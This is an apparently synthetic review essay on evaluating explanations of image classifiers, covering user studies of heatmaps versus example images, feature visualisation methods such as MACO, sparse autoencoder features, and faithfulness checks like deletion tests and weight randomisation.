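The same reweighting removed most of the difference between techniques on ImageNet. The confidence score alone gave 84.79% and the best heatmap gave 88.77%, while neighbours also gained about 4 points over the confidence score. The finding that neighbours beat heatmaps on ImageNet therefore depends largely on a sample with unusually many errors and adversarial images. A hospital or factory whose classifier is usually right might see no difference between the two techniques.

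The researchers also tested 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning. The six who used neighbours were right 76.67% of the time, against 68.00% for the five who used Grad-CAM. This suggests that Grad-CAM is less helpful than neighbours even to people who know how it works, but the evidence is weak with so few participants. They were also experts in the technique rather than in the things photographed.

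### Neighbours with and without their labels

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, used examples that weren't images. Their 26 participants, most of whom had experience with machine learning, either judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 or guessed someone's profession from a short biography. They first decided 16 cases without the AI, then saw them again with its prediction and an explanation, and reasoned aloud. For half of the cases, the explanation was a LIME bar chart or LIME word highlights. For the other half, it was the two most similar training cases, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer.

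The AI was right on 62.5% of the cases. Participants' average accuracy was:

| | Alone | With AI and LIME | With AI and two neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

When the AI was right, people were more accurate with either type of explanation than they had been alone. When it was wrong, people with LIME did worse than they had alone, while people with neighbours did about the same. Chen and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory because only 13 people did each task. Nobody saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, so the gain over working alone combines the effects of the prediction and the explanation. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) acknowledges the same limitation in a similar test that uses AI models in place of people.

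The detailed counts give a good idea of why neighbours helped. There were 78 decisions in which participants had neighbours and the AI was wrong. This table divides them by how the AI had done on the two neighbours, adding the two tasks together:

| AI's predictions for the neighbours | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|
| Both wrong | 20 of 23 |
| One wrong | 5 of 22 |
| Both right | 9 of 33 |

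Participants caught nearly all of the AI's errors when it had also failed on both neighbours, but only about a quarter of its other errors. In this sample, whenever the AI failed on both neighbours, its prediction for the case itself was also wrong. The benefit probably came mainly from the labels that revealed those failures, rather than from seeing similar cases.

Participants' comments suggest another reason. Some said that the highlighting led them to scan the coloured words instead of reading the biography. The neighbours were separate from the text, so people could read it first and form their own opinion.

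Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, left the labels off the example images so that the examples and the heatmaps would contain comparable information. Their 274 participants identified birds in 12 photographs, using a reference picture of each species. They gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. The AI was right on 7 of the 12 photographs. Depending on the group, its suggestion came with no explanation, a SHAP heatmap, two similar training photographs, or those photographs with SHAP highlights on them.

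They measured two kinds of good decision: switching to the AI's answer when the participant was wrong and the AI was right, and keeping a correct answer when the AI was wrong.

| | Accuracy before AI | Accuracy after AI | Switched to a right answer | Kept a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| SHAP heatmap | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Similar photographs | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
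| Both combined | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

Participants who saw examples followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Compared with no explanation, similar photographs made people switch from a wrong answer to a correct one about 8 percentage points more often, but also made them abandon correct answers about 9 points more often. Each participant probably had about three chances to make each kind of switch, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. None of the explanations improved accuracy more than the AI's suggestion alone, and combining examples with heatmaps gave no extra benefit.

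The missing labels could explain why these results seem to contradict those of Chen and colleagues. Without labels, participants couldn't see that the AI had failed on similar birds. The experiments also differed in their tasks and participants, and thinking aloud may have made people examine the examples more carefully. Repeating the bird task with labels on the photographs would be an easy way to test their effect.

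Casolin and colleagues ended their experiment with a forward simulation, in which participants predicted the AI's suggestion. When the AI was wrong and the examples all showed the species it had chosen, people with examples were about 34 points better at this than people with heatmaps. The photographs almost revealed the answer, since participants only had to name the bird in them. As in the food study by Buçinca and colleagues, better predictions of the AI's output didn't lead to better decisions.

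### Examples that don't match the prediction

Similar photographs can also show a different species from the one the AI predicts. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, tested how people react to this. Their 136 participants, many of them birdwatchers, identified 12 birds before and after seeing the AI's prediction. One group saw three similar photographs without species names, and the other saw a generated sentence about the bird's appearance. No group saw heatmaps, so the study compares examples only with text.

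For each participant, the AI was right on six birds and wrong on six, and half of the explanations in each group were incorrect. An incorrect set of photographs included at least two birds of a species other than the predicted one. An incorrect sentence contained a factual error, such as describing a grey head on a species that doesn't have one.

Among the 83 participants who did well on a bird test, the photographs had a large effect on responses to wrong predictions. When these participants had identified a bird correctly and the AI then disagreed, they kept their answer 57% of the time if the photographs were incorrect, but only 29% of the time if all three showed the predicted species. The quality of the sentences had a much smaller effect.

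Spitzer and colleagues conclude that examples can be more deceptive than text. That's true when three matching photographs support a wrong prediction, but mismatched photographs also warned people that something had gone wrong, and they put some people off correct predictions. Whether participants got photographs or text had no clear overall effect on their accuracy. In the X-ray study, clinicians similarly responded more to the quality of heatmaps than to the quality of texts. In both experiments, people seem to have noticed bad pictures more easily than bad sentences.

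More recent work looks at how to choose the examples. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) compares ordinary nearest neighbours with neighbours that share features typical of the category. The new method helped non-experts notice misclassifications in an unfamiliar subject and decide in about 13 seconds instead of 16. In *Comparables XAI* (2026), users preferred examples close to the case and considered distant ones less reliable. The Gordon setter is a reason not to rely on that preference alone, since close neighbours can make a wrong breed look right. Neither study repeats the comparison with heatmaps on ImageNet, but they suggest that a result for one way of choosing examples may not hold for another.

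### Heatmaps that helped factory workers and radiologists

The best evidence in favour of heatmaps comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), which tested people on work that resembled their own jobs. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 employees checked 200 photographs of circuit boards for defects. In the United States, 113 radiologists checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone saw an AI score from 0 to 100, and about half of each group, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the suspicious areas.

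| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right AI outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two success rates, one for images with a defect or lesion and one for images without. Only 14% of the images had a defect or lesion, so people could have scored well on plain accuracy by approving everything. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 points for the workers (95% confidence interval roughly 3 to 12) and by 4.7 points for the radiologists (roughly 1 to 8). Neither group took longer with heatmaps.

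Workers with heatmaps followed more of the AI's right outputs and also overruled more of its wrong ones, which is a strong result for this field. Nearly three-quarters of them did better than the AI alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%.

The radiologists' results are more mixed. Senoner and colleagues write that experts with heatmaps were more likely to overrule wrong predictions, but radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer of them than those without. With heatmaps, the radiologists improved by raising fewer false alarms but found no more lesions. The figures for wrong predictions are uncertain because the AI's published accuracy implies that it made only five errors on the circuit boards and five on the X-rays.

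### Why the results differ from those on ImageNet

Expertise may explain part of the difference, but it can't be the main reason heatmaps helped. Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit-board task with online workers who had no experience of it, and heatmaps improved their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as for the factory employees.

A better explanation is that the tasks require different information. A circuit-board inspector has to find one missing component among many, and a heatmap shows where to look. Once the inspector looks there, it's usually clear whether the component is missing, so the AI's claim is quick to check, as it is with the coloured path through a maze. Someone looking at a photograph of a bee eater can easily find the bird but needs to know what kind it is, which a coloured patch doesn't show.

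The heatmaps also differed in what they showed. The factory used anomaly maps, which mark where a board differs from a faultless one, and that is nearly the definition of a defect. Grad-CAM marks the regions that raised the score for a label, which may cover the whole animal. The finding that heatmaps help factory workers therefore applies to anomaly maps and may not hold for Grad-CAM.

As in the study of text and heatmaps for chest X-rays, the results also depend on how often the AI is right. It was right on 97.5% of the circuit boards and 90% of the X-rays, compared with about a third of the images in the table from Nguyen and colleagues. With heatmaps, the radiologists followed right outputs 9.7 points more often and overruled wrong ones 6.9 points less often. At 90% AI accuracy, this raises the share of correct decisions by about 8 points:

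$$0.9\times 9.7-0.1\times 6.9\approx 8.0$$

If the radiologists had behaved the same way with an AI that was right only a third of the time, they would have lost about 1.4 points:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 9.7-\tfrac{2}{3}\times 6.9\approx -1.4$$

The same heatmaps could therefore have seemed useless or slightly harmful in a test with Nguyen and colleagues' mix of images. This is only a rough guide, because people would probably adjust to such a bad AI. The mix of images also doesn't explain the result for factory workers, who got better at both kinds of case.

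*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) supports the view that the task matters. It reanalyses two older experiments on judging text, one of which compared neighbours with LIME heatmaps, and finds that explanations can improve on unaided performance much more in some tasks than in others. It suggests testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack. For circuit boards that would be a location, and for unfamiliar birds it might be a labelled photograph.

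Senoner and colleagues didn't test example images against heatmaps, so their results don't show which is better. Every factory worker had a reference photograph of a faultless board, whether or not they also had a heatmap. The heatmap may have worked so well partly because it showed them which spot to compare with the photograph. Casolin and colleagues' combined explanations brought no such benefit, perhaps because their SHAP highlights covered features that the similar birds shared, whereas an inspector needs to see what is different.

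## Pictures of what intermediate layers respond to

A feature visualisation depicts what activates a unit inside the network, regardless of the input, so it can't help someone decide whether a particular bird is a lorikeet the way similar photographs can. It is meant to supply information that heatmaps leave out. Thomas Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, reports that heatmaps were enough to identify biases in simple settings but were of little use to people in complex ones. One of the two reasons he considers is that heatmaps show which parts of an image matter to the model but not what it detects there.

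These pictures also need a different user test. Researchers ask people to predict how strongly the unit will respond to new images, because asking them to accept or reject a label would make little sense. This is forward simulation of a hidden unit instead of the model's output. The right answers come from running the network, so no expert has to supply them. But someone could predict a unit's responses perfectly without knowing whether any of the network's labels depend on it.

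### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first such test on intermediate layers. They used Inception V1 (GoogLeNet), the network that *Feature Visualization* had made familiar. They treated each feature map as one unit and took the average over the map's cells as its activation.

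In each trial, participants saw nine reference images that activated the map strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. Between the two sets were two new ImageNet photographs, one from each end of the map's range. Participants picked the photograph they thought would activate the map strongly, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learned the right answer. In some trials the reference images were synthetic, made with the method of *Feature Visualization*. In others they were natural photographs, which the researchers had intended as a simple baseline.

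Ten people took part in the main experiment. They chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% of the time with natural ones. Without any reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. They were also more confident with natural images and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

A further experiment with 23 people varied how many reference images they saw and whether these included weakly activating ones:

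| Reference images | Synthetic | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | about 65% | 73% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 72% | 91% |

People did better with natural images than with synthetic ones in every version of the test, and showing more images helped. Publications often show a single synthetic image of each unit, but people who saw only that in this test scored only about 15 points better than guessing.

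The score for 18 natural images was almost the same in both experiments, but the score for 18 synthetic ones fell from 82% to 72%. The advantage of natural images was therefore between 10 and 19 points, and a study with so few participants can't estimate it more precisely. Inexperience probably doesn't explain the drop, because experts and lay people in the larger group did about equally well.

Borowski and colleagues also checked whether the units shown in publications are unusually easy to understand. People did slightly better on hand-picked units than on random ones, but the difference was not significant. Some participants found the synthetic pictures intuitive, while others found them exhausting or saw no recognisable concept in them. The researchers were often surprised that participants had found the right answer.

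One objection is that natural reference images have an unfair advantage when the images to choose between are natural too. Borowski and colleagues reply that users want to know how a network treats real photographs. That's a good reason to use photographs in the test, but participants may still have matched similar scenes without working out what the unit responds to. The researchers also chose the two photographs from opposite ends of the unit's response range, making them as easy to tell apart as possible, to measure the best performance that the reference images allow. People would probably do worse on ordinary photographs.

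### Covering part of one photograph

Supporters of feature visualisation claim that synthetic pictures isolate the cause of a unit's response. Photographs do this less well, because things that occur together in the world also occur together in photographs. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, the photographs that activate it most will also contain noses, ears and fur.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit of Inception V1 and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. The patch was placed where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. Someone who knows what causes the unit's response should be able to see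 which patch covers the cause.

The study involved 323 crowd workers. The main results come from 250 of them who passed checks on their attention and effort, divided equally among five conditions:

| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine synthetic pictures | 67–68% |
| Nine photographs | 66–67% |
| Five photographs and four synthetic pictures | 66–67% |
| Nine photographs, blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |

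All four kinds of reference image did significantly better than none, but there were no significant differences among them.

Even the improvement over no images was small. The researchers tried simple rules that ignore the reference images. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object uncovered was correct 63% of the time, and so was choosing the copy whose square covers the more uniform area, such as blue sky. Participants who saw the reference images scored only about 4 points higher than either rule.

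Careless participants are unlikely to be the reason, because two of the researchers took the whole test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers. The move from a laboratory to an online platform did not cause the change either, because crowd workers also did better with natural images when they repeated the original task with some of the original units.

### Why the advantage of photographs disappeared

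A hypothetical unit might respond to dogs' eyes. In the original test, participants see nine photographs of dogs' faces and nine of things like bridges and dinner plates, then choose between a terrier and a suspension bridge. The terrier is the obvious answer, even to participants who wrongly believe the unit responds to ears or fur. The synthetic pictures might instead show glossy dark discs in a swirl of brown strokes. Participants who recognise these as eyes will choose the terrier, but those who see buttons or bubbles may have to guess.

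In the occlusion test, both choices are the same photograph of the terrier, with a square covering its eyes in one copy and its ears in the other. The nine photographs of dogs are much less help here because they all show both eyes and ears. Overall similarity made the terrier an easy choice before, but it no longer favours either answer.

The synthetic picture should work better in this case, because it contains eyes and no ears. But participants still have to recognise the eyes, and many real units respond to features that are harder to name. Scores varied widely from unit to unit. One of the easier units seemed to respond to a combination of yellow and black, which was visible in both the reference images and the test photographs. For one of the hardest, neither set of images made it clear what the unit responded to.

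The blurred photographs showed participants which part of each photograph mattered most, yet scores were no higher than with ordinary photographs. Perhaps people already knew where to look and still couldn't tell what mattered there. The squares were also a fixed size and shape, so they often can't have covered the relevant feature exactly.

There was also much less room for a difference to appear in the occlusion test. Synthetic images had raised accuracy by about 32 points in the original test and natural images by about 42, but in the occlusion test synthetic images raised it by only about 7. If natural images had kept the same relative advantage, they would have raised it by about 9. That 2-point gap would have been too small to detect, because the study's error margins were 3 to 5 points. The 10-point lead of natural images therefore disappeared, but the two kinds of image may not be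 exactly equal.

### A method for newer networks

Both experiments used the synthesis method of *Feature Visualization*. On more recent networks, this method tends to produce pictures full of fine, noisy patterns that people can't interpret. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, proposed a method called MACO to prevent this.

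MACO relies on the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. People recognise objects mainly from the phases. MACO therefore fixes the magnitudes $r$ at their average over the photographs in ImageNet and searches only for the phases $\varphi$ that activate the unit most:

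$$\varphi^*=\arg\max_{\varphi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image, $\tau$ crops it at random and adds a little noise, $a$ is the unit's activation, and $\mathbb{E}_{\tau}$ is the average over many of these random changes. Because the magnitudes are fixed, the picture can't contain more fine detail than an average photograph. MACO also doesn't need a second network trained to model photographs.

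Making the pictures readable still reduces how strongly they activate the target unit. When Fel and colleagues removed the cropping and noise, activation more than doubled, but the pictures looked less like natural images.

The user test had 191 participants, recruited online. Those who scored significantly below chance were excluded, leaving 174. Participants did a version of the occlusion task. Each saw pictures made with the older method, pictures made with MACO, MACO pictures with the less important areas faded out by a mask, or no pictures. Everyone answered questions about three networks: VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer (ViT), a newer design that divides an image into patches and compares them with one another.

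The differences below are in log-odds, and each has a standard error of 0.13:

| Comparison | Difference in log-odds | Odds of a correct answer multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| MACO against no pictures | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| Masked MACO against no pictures | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| MACO against the older method | 0.66 | 1.9 |
| Masked MACO against the older method | 0.43 | 1.5 |

All four differences are significant. Someone who was right 60% of the time without pictures would be right about 79% of the time with MACO, or 75% with the masked version. The synthesis technique can therefore make a large difference to accuracy even when the format, a grid of synthetic pictures, stays the same.

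Scores with the older method's pictures did not differ significantly from scores without pictures, but this doesn't contradict Zimmermann and colleagues. The figures in the table imply a difference of about 0.26, which would raise a score of 60% to about 66%. Zimmermann and colleagues found nearly the same gain, and this study may have been too small to confirm it.

MACO's results may not apply to intermediate layers, however. The units it tested came from the output layer, where each one stands for a class such as peacock, broccoli or hot dog. A participant who recognises broccoli in the picture knows to look for broccoli in the photograph. An intermediate unit may respond to a texture or to a mixture of things that has no name.

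The task can be much easier with classes than with intermediate units. In a pilot with 42 people, Fel and colleagues placed the less harmful square as Zimmermann and colleagues had, where it left the activation highest. People without pictures got 83% right, because that square often covered only the background. The same placement had given 60% with intermediate units. For the main study, Fel and colleagues moved that square to a different object or another part of the same object.

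The study also had no group that saw natural photographs. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research found such photographs more useful than feature visualisations, and a few photographs of broccoli might have worked as well as MACO.

### Are larger networks harder to understand?

Participants in the MACO study found the ViT the hardest network to predict. Their odds of a correct answer were about 1.6 times higher for ResNet50 and 1.4 times higher for VGG16. Depth alone doesn't explain the difficulty, because ResNet50 has 50 layers and VGG16 has 16, yet ResNet50 was no harder to predict and if anything slightly easier (p = .056).

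The ViT differs from the other two in design as well as size, and the study included only one network of each kind. The comparison also averages over all participants, including those who saw no pictures. The ViT may have scored lower because the effects of its squares were harder to guess, even if its pictures were just as clear.

Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO helps people understand deeper models while the older method does not. Their statistical model supports this less directly than it seems to, because it estimated a single effect of each method across all three networks. It therefore can't show that MACO's advantage was larger, or even present, for the ViT. A statistical model that allowed different effects for each network fitted almost equally well.

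### Splitting activations into features

All of these pictures depend on a unit responding to something that a picture can show. Many units respond to several unrelated things, like the unit for cats, foxes and cars. A leading explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have units, so each concept is a pattern across several units and each unit is part of several patterns.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those patterns. It is a small additional network that rewrites a list of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a much longer list. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, use a version with these two steps:

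$$f(z)=\mathrm{TopK}(zW_{\text{enc}}+b_{\text{enc}})\qquad \hat z=f(z)W_{\text{dec}}+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $z$ holds the activations at one position in the image. The encoder gives every feature a score, and TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the others to zero. The decoder estimates the original activations from those $k$ scores, and training adjusts the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ until the estimate $\hat z$ is close to $z$. Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's pattern of activations.

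Suppose a toy network has two units and its images contain stripes, fur and wheels. Stripes activate only the first unit and fur only the second, while wheels activate both equally. The autoencoder scores stripes as $z_1-z_2$, fur as $z_2-z_1$ and wheels as $(z_1+z_2)/2$, and keeps the highest score:

| Unit activations | Stripes score | Fur score | Wheels score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 5 | −5 | 2.5 | Stripes, 5 |
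| (0, 3) | −3 | 3 | 1.5 | Fur, 3 |
| (4, 4) | 0 | 0 | 4 | Wheels, 4 |

Nobody could tell stripes from wheels by looking only at the first unit. The autoencoder separates them, and the score it keeps is enough to rebuild both activations in each row.

In a real autoencoder, the features are only numbers in a list, so somebody has to find out what feature 4443 stands for. This is the same problem as explaining a unit, but now there are thousands of features. Researchers hope that each feature will be easier to explain than a unit.

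### Images or a sentence for the same feature

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that compares images and text as explanations of such features. They trained autoencoders on two vision models, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. Each model represents each image patch with 1,024 numbers, which the autoencoder turned into 16,384 features, with about 32 active per patch.

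They explained each feature in several ways. One was a set of photographs that activate it strongly, with colours marking the active patches. They could add photographs that activate it weakly, or edited versions of the strongly activating ones. For an edited version, they weakened or amplified the feature inside the vision model:

$$h'=h+(\gamma-1)\,z_k w_k$$

Here $h$ is the model's description of a patch, $z_k$ is the strength of feature $k$ and $w_k$ is its pattern of activations. Setting $\gamma=0$ removes the feature and $\gamma=2$ doubles it. A separate decoder network then turns the altered descriptions back into a picture. For example, one feature activated on birds with pale tails, but the photographs did not show whether it responded to the tail's colour, the bird's pose or whether the bird was flying. Amplifying the feature turned the tail white in the edited pictures.

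GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model that accepts images, wrote the one-sentence text explanation from the photographs that strongly activated the feature. In the test, the same model received an explanation and two photographs and predicted which photograph activated the feature more. The photographs in each pair were similar overall but differed strongly in how much they activated the feature, so recognising the general subject was not enough to choose correctly.

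For each combination of vision model and image collection, the benchmark had 1,000 features with five pairs each. The NABirds and CUB collections contain photographs of birds. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The percentages of correct predictions for DINOv3 were as follows.

| Explanation | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
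| Strongly activating images | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Strongly activating and edited images | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Strongly and weakly activating images | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

The top two rows compare formats fairly, because the sentence came from the same strongly activating images. Images did better by 3.5 to 5.9 points on birds and cars but by only 0.6 points on ImageNet, whose categories are broader. It is probably easier to convey "dog" in a sentence than a particular pattern of feathers. With SigLIP 2, the sentence also scored lowest on all four collections.

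The other rows give GPT-5.6-Terra more evidence than the sentence was based on. Gu and colleagues therefore ran a smaller comparison, with 200 features from NABirds, in which each sentence drew on exactly the images it competed with:

| Evidence | As one sentence | As images |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly activating images | 62.9 | 63.4 |
| Strongly activating and edited images | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Strongly and weakly activating images | 67.3 | 69.4 |
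| All three kinds of image | 67.1 | 72.9 |

When the evidence came only from strongly activating images, GPT-5.6-Terra's score hardly depended on whether it received sentences or images. Adding weakly activating images raised the score by 4.4 points for sentences and 6 points for images, so the choice of evidence mattered more than the format. This agrees with the experiments by Borowski and colleagues, where seeing images that activate a unit only weakly also helped people.

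The gap between formats grew to 5.8 points with all three kinds of image. Gu and colleagues suggest that a concise sentence can't hold that much information. But their instructions allowed only one sentence, so a paragraph might have narrowed the gap.

The small differences in this table may well be noise. Strongly activating images from NABirds with DINOv3 scored 66.3% with all 1,000 features, but 63.4% and 70.6% in two comparisons that used 200 features in what appears to be the same condition. The choice of features can evidently change the scores by several points.

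When the researchers fed the edited pictures back into the vision model, the feature changed in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. The decoder network may reproduce the change inaccurately or add other details. This may explain why edited pictures improved the results by only a point or two when natural photographs were already present, and lowered them in some ImageNet tests.

No people took this test, so it's unknown whether they would also do better with images than with sentences, or whether a language model's scores predict those of human participants. Some of Borowski and colleagues' participants found synthetic pictures exhausting, whereas GPT-5.6-Terra can compare a screenful of photographs without getting tired.

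A high score also does not mean that the feature influences the model's output. Gu and colleagues took a step towards testing this by linking features of single patches to features of the model's summary of the whole image, which is closer to its predictions. Altering the patch features that their method ranked highest changed the summary feature about 33 times as much as altering randomly chosen active ones. The alterations themselves were only about four times as large, so the ranking does seem to identify influential features. This still does not explain why the model assigns a particular label.

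### Describing features in words

Researchers usually name a feature by showing a language model the photographs that most activate the feature and asking what they have in common. Ferrando and colleagues tried a method that needs no photographs, which they call steering. They gave a vision-language model a blank white image, added one feature's pattern to the activations inside the model's image encoder, and asked the model to describe the image.

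They tested it on the image encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3, and also combined the two methods by steering the model while it looked at five strongly activating photographs. To check a description, they had an image generator draw pictures from it and measured whether those pictures activated the feature. The scores below give the chance that a generated picture activates the feature more than a randomly chosen photograph does, so 0.5 would mean that the description was useless:

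| Basis of the description | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with a blank image | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Five photographs with heatmaps | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Steering with those five photographs | 0.838 | 0.833 |

Steering alone gave the worst descriptions on average, although they improved as the language model got larger. But it avoided a common mistake in descriptions based on photographs, which is to include objects unrelated to the feature. One feature's photographs led to the description "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", although the bird probably had nothing to do with the feature. Steering produced a description of thin, intertwined branches with dark berries.

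Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features on which the two methods differed most by one of their measures. For each encoder, descriptions based on photographs with heatmaps misidentified a background feature as an animal in 125 cases. When the researchers covered the inactive parts of the photographs instead of colouring the active ones, this happened in only 23 cases for Gemma 3 and 19 for InternVL3. These 300 features are not typical, but the difference suggests that a language model shown a heatmap can still describe the main object instead of the highlighted area.

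However, covering the inactive parts was no better overall than using heatmaps. For Gemma 3, descriptions from the covered photographs scored 0.723 on the generated-picture test, compared with 0.791 for those from photographs with heatmaps. The surroundings seem to mislead the model about some features but help it identify others.

Ferrando and colleagues also used measures that compare a description directly with photographs, such as the overlap between the region it names and the active patches. These measures may miss important differences. In the NABirds tests by Gu and colleagues, two of them hardly changed when the language model received more evidence about a feature, although the model's predictions became clearly more accurate. It is therefore better to test a feature's description by what it lets someone predict. The two-photograph task of Borowski and colleagues would work for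 this, with a sentence in place of the reference images.

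## Judging explanations without human users

User tests are slow and expensive. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) paid 48 people £6.50 each to rate six explanations on eight scales, and collected 138,016 ratings from a language model. Collecting that many ratings from people at the same rate of pay would have taken almost 2,900 participants and cost nearly £19,000. User tests also often show no benefit from explanations. *Explanations are a Means to an End* cites a meta-analysis of 370 results from experiments on AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

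Before running user tests, researchers can check an explanation against the model it explains, ask a language model to rate it, or calculate the most it could help users. These methods can help them choose which explanations to test, but each works better for some formats than for others.

### Deleting what a heatmap highlights

If a heatmap shows what the model relied on, removing the highlighted pixels should change the output. Researchers rank the pixels by importance, blank out the top few per cent, run the model again, and repeat with more pixels. The faster the model's score falls, the more faithful the heatmap is.

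In this invented example, two techniques explain why a classifier gave an X-ray a score of 0.90 for pneumonia:

| Pixels removed | Score after deletion, heatmap A | Score after deletion, heatmap B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Top 10% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Top 20% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Top 30% | 0.20 | 0.55 |

The average drop is 0.57 for heatmap A and 0.22 for heatmap B, so A does better at finding the pixels that mattered.

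A blanked-out patch also makes the X-ray unlike any image in the classifier's training data, which may be partly why the score falls. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) describes a variant called ROAR, which masks the supposedly important parts and then retrains the model. But the retrained model can learn to use whatever is left, so it is no longer quite the same model that the explanation was meant to describe.

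### Randomising the model's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a more basic check. A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so a heatmap that explains the network should change when its weights are replaced with random numbers. Suppose a model computes $3x_1+x_2$. Its gradients are its weights, 3 and 1, so they change when the weights do. A technique that still gave 3 and 1 after the change would not be explaining this model.

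The researchers randomised image networks one layer at a time, starting nearest the output, and compared each new heatmap with the original. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their heatmaps hardly changed even when no trained weights were left. These heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model.

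In a related test, the researchers trained a network on shuffled labels, so it could only memorise them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

Looking at the heatmaps isn't enough for this check. With integrated gradients, a bird was still recognisable in the heatmap after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But the heatmap no longer correctly showed which pixels counted for the label and which against it, and its rank correlation with the original fell to about zero when the comparison included signs.

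In 2016, Selvaraju and colleagues ran user tests with pictures from the two techniques that failed. The pictures helped people name the object in a photograph, probably in part because clear outlines make objects easy to recognise. A technique can therefore help people with some tasks while showing little about what the network learned.

Whether a technique passes also depends on how researchers run the check. By one measure of visual similarity, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two failing techniques. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results also depend on the images, since Guided Backpropagation passed when each image contained two objects and only one determined the label. Researchers still use the check on newer networks, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), but passing it shows only that a heatmap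 depends on the weights, not that it describes them accurately.

### Editing the input of a text explanation

An explanation written as a sentence doesn't include a score for each part of the input, so a test can't rank the parts and delete them in order. Atanasova and colleagues instead insert a word or short phrase into the input. If this changes the model's answer, the new explanation should mention the inserted text.

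One of their models had to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. The first described a man in a black suit playing in an orchestra, and the second was "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neither" and explained that not all men are tall. When the researchers changed "a suit" to "a blue suit" in the second sentence, the model switched to "contradiction", but its explanation was "A man is not a tall person." This explanation counts as unfaithful under the test because it leaves out "blue", the word that changed the answer.

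The researchers tested four small language models on three collections of questions and found such an omission in 31% to 59% of cases. These figures depend on how thoroughly the researchers search. For one model, random insertions exposed omissions in 42% of cases, insertions from a trained editor in 46%, and the two together in 59%. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tries 20 insertions per case, so its percentages aren't comparable with these either.

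The test can also fail a correct explanation. The inserted word may have changed the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to another part of the input, in which case the explanation is right to leave the word out. Atanasova and colleagues assume that this is rare. Conversely, a bad explanation can pass, since one that repeated the whole input would always do so.

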